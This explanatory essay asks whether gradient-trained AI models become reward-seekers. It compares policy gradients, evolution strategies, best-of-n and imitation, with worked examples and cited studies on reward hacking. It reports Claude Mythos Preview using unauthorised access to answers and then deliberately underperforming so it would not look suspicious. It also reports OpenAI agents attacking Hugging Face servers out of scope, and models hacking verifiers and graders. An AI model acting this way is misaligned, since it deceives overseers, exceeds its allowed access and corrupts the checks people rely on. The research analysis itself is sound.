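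A model may follow its grader because it values approval for its own sake or because it wants to avoid being modified. Even a perfect measurement of the grader gap would not distinguish these motives, because either would lead the model to respond to a change in what the grader rewards. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to make the model believe that the grader's approval no longer affected whether it would be modified.

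### Signs of grader awareness inside models

Anthropic has looked for similar tendencies in its own models and published the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Højmark and colleagues summarise several findings from the 2026 cards. Early in training, copies of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit. A monitor of the model's internal activity also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

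In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic researchers identified a pattern of internal activity that corresponded to thinking about a grader. They then used a technique called steering to suppress it while the model worked on training tasks. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. This is better evidence of reward-seeking than a chain of thought that mentions graders, because it shows that the model's representation of the grader affected what it did.

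According to the system card, suppressing grader awareness mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders had encouraged, and did not seriously increase misbehaviour. The awareness seemed to be mostly a passive belief that someone would grade the work, although the model sometimes appeared to act deliberately to satisfy the grader. The awareness was concentrated in coding tasks where cheating was easy, and was weaker in ordinary use. The finding supports limited reward-seeking in some settings, but it is not evidence either way about whether the model is a reward optimizer, because Anthropic did not make the model choose between reward and the task.

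Another case shows why a high score is a poor guide to what a model is pursuing. Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that pursued only the highest score, and did not expect anyone to check, would have submitted the correct answers. Claude Mythos Preview acted on a belief about what an overseer would accept, which counts as reward-seeking in the broad sense of Højmark and colleagues. It may have been protecting its score from being cancelled, or trying to avoid getting caught for some other reason.

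### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security evaluation. Khursheed and colleagues note that the agents had acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. They suggest that one factor may be training that rewards a model for breaking rules it has learned.

Knowingly breaking a rule does not show what the agents wanted. They were seeking reward if they attacked because of what they believed a grader would reward, but they may instead have been set on completing the task by any means. Telling these apart would require a test in which the agents could get the reward or complete the task, but not both.

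## Whether gradient-trained models are more dangerous than others

The reader who questioned Turner also asked whether gradient ascent makes models more dangerous, and Turner did not answer. The answer depends on the alternative. A developer could instead evolve a model by trial and error, pick the best of many outputs, train a model to copy people, or program a planner with an explicit goal. The answer also depends on which danger we mean. A system might exploit its grader's mistakes, learn a goal nobody intended, or pursue reward itself. The boat that circled for points shows that a system can exploit its grader without pursuing reward.

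### Evolution

An evolution strategy makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each copy, and moves the parameters towards the alterations that scored well. It climbs a smoothed version of the expected return:

J_h(θ) = E[J(θ + hε)]

Here ε is a list of random numbers, one for each parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and h sets the size of the alterations. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give the standard estimate of its gradient from N copies:

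(R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + … + R_Nε_N) / (Nh)

where R₁ is the reward of the first copy, and so on. The average of this estimate over many batches is exactly the gradient of J_h(θ).

We can try this on the one-parameter trash robot at θ = 0, using h = 0.1 and two copies with ε = 1 and ε = −1. The copies have θ = 0.1 and θ = −0.1, and they bin 52.5 and 47.5 per cent of the cans. The estimate is (0.525 − 0.475) / 0.2 = 0.25, which matches the slope that REINFORCE climbs. Although researchers call evolution strategies gradient-free because the program never works backwards through the network, the method is gradient ascent on a smoothed reward. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) says the same of the version that researchers proposed in 2017 as an alternative to reinforcement learning.

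Smoothing can change which policy scores highest. Suppose a policy with one parameter earns a reward of 1 in a stretch 0.01 wide, 0.8 in a separate stretch 1 wide, and nothing elsewhere. The narrow stretch contains the global maximum of J(θ). With h = 0.1, however, only about 4 per cent of the copies made at its centre land inside it, so the smoothed reward there is about 0.04, while at the centre of the wide stretch it is still about 0.8. An evolution strategy therefore selects for policies that still earn reward after small random changes. This helps the developer if the narrow stretch is an exploit and the wide one is honest work, but hurts in the reverse case.

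Genetic algorithms keep a population of parameter settings, discard those with low scores, and make altered copies of the rest, without estimating a slope. Random search draws parameter settings at random and keeps the best. If a developer draws settings until one earns full reward, the probability of getting each kind of policy is its share of all the settings that would earn full reward, as in the coin game calculation. Random search is useless for a large network because almost every random setting produces nonsense, but it shows that high reward would fail to reveal a model's goal even without gradients.

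Turner's arguments against reward pursuit apply less well to these methods than to policy gradients. His objection that Christiano compared only final scores has little force against a genetic algorithm, which does compare whole policies by their scores. If it happens to produce a policy that pursues reward and scores highest, it keeps that policy. Turner's raspberry-loving agent could protect its goal from a policy gradient by never eating a blueberry, but a genetic algorithm alters copies of the agent before they act. A copy with a weaker aversion to blueberries might eat one, get a reward of 100, and replace the original. The agent's choices can't prevent this, although an aversion that survived most alterations might.

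### Finetuning on successful answers

A developer can also let a model attempt a task many times, discard the failures, and train it to imitate its own successes. This looks like supervised learning, but its first step points in the same direction as a policy gradient. Let R be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Averaging over successes alone is the same as multiplying every attempt by R, which removes the failures, and dividing by the success rate:

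E[∇log π(a|s) | R = 1] = E[R ∇log π(a|s)] / P(R = 1) = ∇J(θ) / J(θ)

The numerator is the policy gradient. The denominator is J(θ), because the average of a reward that is always 0 or 1 is the probability of success. The expected update is therefore the policy gradient multiplied by a positive number.

For the trash robot at θ = 0, the policy gradient is 0.25 and the success rate is 0.5, so the update from successes is 0.5. At θ = −10, on the plateau described earlier, the update from successes is almost 1, but the robot needs about 22,000 attempts on average to produce one success.

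The equivalence holds only while the successes come from the current policy, so the developer has to collect new attempts before every update. If the model keeps training on the first batch, the method gradually turns into copying a fixed set of answers. The equivalence also fails if the developer keeps the same number of successes for each question, because hard questions then count for more than they do in J(θ). The method offers no special protection against faulty grading, since any hack the grader accepts is included among the successes.

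### Choosing the best of several outputs

Best-of-n, the method of returning the highest-scoring of n answers, leaves the parameters alone. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a limit on how far this moves the system from the base model:

divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is the logarithm of how much more likely selection makes each answer, averaged over the answers the system returns. The formula for its limit comes from ranking all possible answers from worst (0) to best (1). If there are no ties, the rank u of the best of n answers has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, the limit is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

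Best-of-n selection also can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. If the base model produces a certain exploit once in a million answers, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million. With n equal to a million, the exploit appears among the candidates about 63 per cent of the time, and the system returns it if it has the highest score. This limit therefore keeps an exploit rare only when n is small compared with the number of answers the base model needs, on average, to produce it.

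When a grader only passes or fails answers, best-of-n also preserves the ratio of hacks to honest answers among those that pass, which policy gradients do not. Suppose that on one question a model hacks the test 40 per cent of the time, passes it honestly 30 per cent of the time, and fails otherwise. Best-of-n picks at random among the answers that pass, so hacks make up four sevenths of the passing answers it picks for any n. Both ways of passing have an advantage of 0.3, so in a softmax policy with one parameter for each kind of answer, the parameters grow at rates of 0.12 for hacking and 0.09 for honest work. Gradient ascent therefore makes hacks more common relative to honest passes, even though both receive the same reward.

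### Copying people and planning

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce demonstrations. It normally uses gradients but no reward, so the update doesn't reinforce answers for fooling a grader. The model can still learn an unintended goal, as the flight-booking assistant did from its user's choices. It can also copy exploits or reward pursuit from the demonstrations. Turner's suggested method for deliberately producing a reward optimizer, training on reward-maximising answers, uses only imitation.

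A planner with an explicit reward function, such as AIXI, pursues reward by construction, with no training and no gradients.

The table compares these methods with policy gradients. Credit assignment means working out which choices led to the reward.

| Method | Selection on reward | Dependence on the starting model | What receives credit | Is a goal written in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Grows with training | High | Single actions or whole answers | No |
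| Evolution strategy | Grows with training | High | Changes to all parameters at once | No |
| Genetic algorithm | Grows with each generation | Falls over many generations | Whole policies | No |
| Random search | Grows slowly with more draws | None | Whole policies | No |
| Finetuning on successes | Grows with each fresh batch | High | Whole answers | No |
| Best-of-n | Limited by n | Very high | Whole answers | Only in the selector |
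| Imitation | None, unless reward selected the demonstrations | Moderate | No reward to assign | No |
| Planner | Grows with the amount of search | None | Predicted outcomes of plans | Yes |

Precise credit assignment makes it easier to learn a narrow exploit. In the example with ten questions and a faulty answer key, a policy gradient can connect the extra point to the answer that earned it. An evolution strategy uses only each copy's total score, so random changes on the other nine questions can easily hide the gain. But a general habit of working out what the grader rewards would raise scores on many questions at once, and coarse credit is enough to reinforce that. An evolution strategy might therefore be slower to learn isolated tricks without being any slower to learn reward-seeking.

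### Exploits found without gradients

Evolutionary methods exploited faulty scoring long before anyone trained language models on reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers. In one, simulated creatures selected for speed grew tall and fell over instead of learning to walk. In another, an evolutionary program that repaired software deleted the file containing the correct output, so that producing no output counted as a perfect match. This tampered with the mechanism that computes the score, even though nothing involved had any notion of a grader. The anecdotes show that grader exploitation doesn't require gradients. They don't include rates, so we can't tell from them whether evolution exploits graders more or less often than reinforcement learning does.

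Changing only a model's prompt can also raise its score without improving its work. Wahi describes a commercial system that searched for better instructions for a language model whose task was to identify defects. One revision adopted the vocabulary an automated judge preferred, which raised the judge's approval rate for the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The model got no better at identifying defects, and its parameters never changed.

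Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model stood in for people's true preferences, and smaller models trained on its ratings served as imperfect graders. Under both methods, the true score rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. They fitted the change in the true score with

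d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for a similar improvement. The graders were the same, but one method changed the parameters and the other did not, and the two methods applied different amounts of optimisation. The comparison does not isolate the gradient.

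Divergence is also not a fair common scale for danger, as a small example from Wahi shows. A base model gives three equally worthless answers with equal probability, and a faulty grader awards a point for the second. A policy that gives the first answer 70 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.280 from the base model and an average score of 0.15. A policy that gives the second answer 40 per cent of the time exploits the grader more, scoring 0.40, even though its divergence is only 0.013.

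In another of Wahi's examples, a model has five possible answers and the grader overrates two rare, poor ones. The true reward is 0.31 for a single sample, 0.68 with best-of-8 and 0.10 with best-of-4096. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where further optimisation starts to do harm the hacking threshold, and proves that under certain conditions there is at most one. A developer who switched from policy gradients to best-of-n would still have to know how large to make n.

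A model trained with policy gradients can pass that point very quickly if it already uses exploits when training starts. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO trained a model that already hacked its verifier often. After only 320 sampled answers, the share that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. All five runs followed this pattern. The experiment shows how fast gradient training can amplify a common exploit, but it has no gradient-free run for comparison.

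### The claim that evolution strategies hack less

The most direct evidence against gradient methods comes from *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which claims that evolution strategies are inherently less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. Qiu, Gan and colleagues finetuned language models with billions of parameters using only about 30 altered copies of the model per update, whereas earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more.

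The experiment behind that claim rewarded a model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, only for giving short answers. The model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when trained using GRPO with little or no penalty for moving away from the original model. A larger penalty prevented this. When trained with an evolution strategy, the model never did this, even without a penalty, and it received about as much reward. In runs without such hacking, the better of the two evolution settings reached an average reward of 0.919 with a divergence from the original model of 0.81, compared with 0.911 and 1.59 for the best GRPO setting. Each figure is an average of four runs.

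The difference in behaviour is real, but several things besides the gradient could have caused it. The evolution strategy optimised a smoothed reward, and its altered copies always chose the most probable next word. GRPO sampled words at random, so it had more chances to produce a nonsense symbol and reinforce it. Running the evolution strategy with random sampling would help separate these explanations. The evidence also comes from a single reward that was unusually easy to exploit, which is a narrow basis for a claim about the method as a whole.

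Qiu and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. One is that choosing each word at random makes a model more likely to sample a hack. The other is smoothing, which works against hacks because copies of a hacked policy with slightly altered parameters usually score badly. Smoothing is a plausible explanation for nonsense symbols, but a less convincing one for flattery or long-windedness, which would probably survive small changes to the parameters.

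A result from Ba and colleagues also makes the first mechanism less certain. They prove that several different policies, each giving one answer, are at least as likely to find a correct answer as a single policy that gives the same number of answers and succeeds at their average rate. For example, if two altered copies succeed 0 and 40 per cent of the time, one try from each finds a correct answer 40 per cent of the time, whereas two tries by a policy that succeeds 20 per cent of the time find one 36 per cent of the time. The proof also holds if "correct" means "accepted by a faulty grader", so a varied population could discover some exploits sooner.

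### What later comparisons found

Three studies from 2026 compared evolution strategies with GRPO again, but none repeated the experiment on short answers. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the code from Qiu and colleagues on two small models and four sets of problems. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, which contradicts the earlier finding that evolution strategies were clearly more accurate. When they trained a model on an arithmetic game, the evolution strategy also lowered its performance on an unrelated common-sense test by about 10 per cent from its best level, while GRPO kept it stable.

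Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, removed GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model, which makes the comparison cleaner. With 300 updates, the evolution strategy was more accurate than GRPO on all four tasks. When the model was trained on the tasks in sequence, a shorter version of the evolution strategy changed the parameters about 90 to 100 times as much as GRPO did. Most of this change seems to have been random drift in directions that hardly affected the task. On the first task, the evolution strategy changed the model's outputs slightly less than GRPO did, as Qiu and colleagues would expect, but its later training on mathematics changed the model's answers about chemistry far more than GRPO's did (0.62 nats against 0.01).

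Qiu and colleagues also argue that evolution strategies are less likely to remove a model's ethical guardrails. Forgetting matters for this safety claim because training that disturbs unrelated abilities could also disturb guardrails, but the evidence on forgetting is mixed. Hoy and colleagues found that the evolution strategy lowered scores on a test of general knowledge but improved instruction following, while GRPO did the reverse. Ba and colleagues attribute the forgetting in earlier work to overfitting on small training sets, and found that other abilities mostly survived under suitable settings.

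Hoy and colleagues also tested models whose parameters lay on a straight line between the two methods' solutions. Accuracy stayed high along the whole line, although the two methods had moved the parameters in almost perpendicular directions. The methods had reached different points in what appears to be one connected region of good parameter settings. The equal scores are again little evidence of how the models would behave in other situations.

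Differences among gradient methods make it harder still to attribute reward hacking to gradient training itself. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GRPO with two other policy gradient methods, DAPO and RLOO, using a reward that was easy to exploit. In a model with 2 billion parameters, GRPO led to far less hacking than the other two. At 8 billion, DAPO did about as well as GRPO, and RLOO did much worse than both. If the choice of gradient method matters this much, and the ranking changes with model size, comparing GRPO with one evolution strategy can't show whether gradient-trained models are more dangerous in general.

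Gradient training can also get some of the claimed benefit of smoothing. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises large gradients during training, which steers the model towards flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters make little difference to the reward. This reduced exploitation of reward models and language-model judges. The result supports the idea that fragile solutions are more likely to be hacks, and suggests that flatness may matter more than whether the program computes a gradient.

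### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) tests trained models in eight situations where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a customer service model asks customers to rate it, and the researchers check whether it leaves out the rating link more often when the customer is angry. In another, the model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and a loose checking program will accept an invented answer.

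In all four pairs of open models tested, the model gamed its specification more often after reinforcement learning for reasoning than before it, with relative increases from 32 to 170 per cent. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 301 per cent in coding tasks and by 43 per cent in other tasks. Because reasoning training relies heavily on mathematics and code, the rise outside coding probably means that the models generalised beyond the exploits they could have practised. This fits the growth in reward-seeking during o3's training.

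The study compares models before and after a further stage of training, but gradient methods produced both sets, so it can't show whether those methods caused the increase in cheating. The later models had seen new data and received more training, and one pair also differed by a stage of training on preferred and rejected answers. The models also differed in ability, and some of the earlier ones could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the increase comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the style of reasoning it taught.

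Imitation may explain the smallest increase among the pairs. The "before" model in that pair had already learned to reason by copying worked answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two models trained by reinforcement learning, so the researchers found the small increase unsurprising. If copying those answers passed on a tendency to game specifications, developers would not avoid the problem by imitating such models instead of using reinforcement learning themselves.

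Most of the eight situations test whether the model exploits a grader. One comes closer to testing for a reward optimizer as Turner defines it, because the model has to choose between a misaligned action that earns high reward and an aligned one that doesn't. Even in that situation, the reward is only described in the prompt.

None of these comparisons tested whether gradient methods produce more reward pursuit than other methods do. To test this, researchers could start from one model and train separate copies with GRPO, an evolution strategy and finetuning on successes, using the same questions and grader. They would stop training each copy at the same average reward, then change what the copies believe about their grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. If only the GRPO copy became more responsive to the grader, that would be evidence that GRPO in particular was the cause. If all three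 did, the more likely cause would be selection by reward, which all three methods share.
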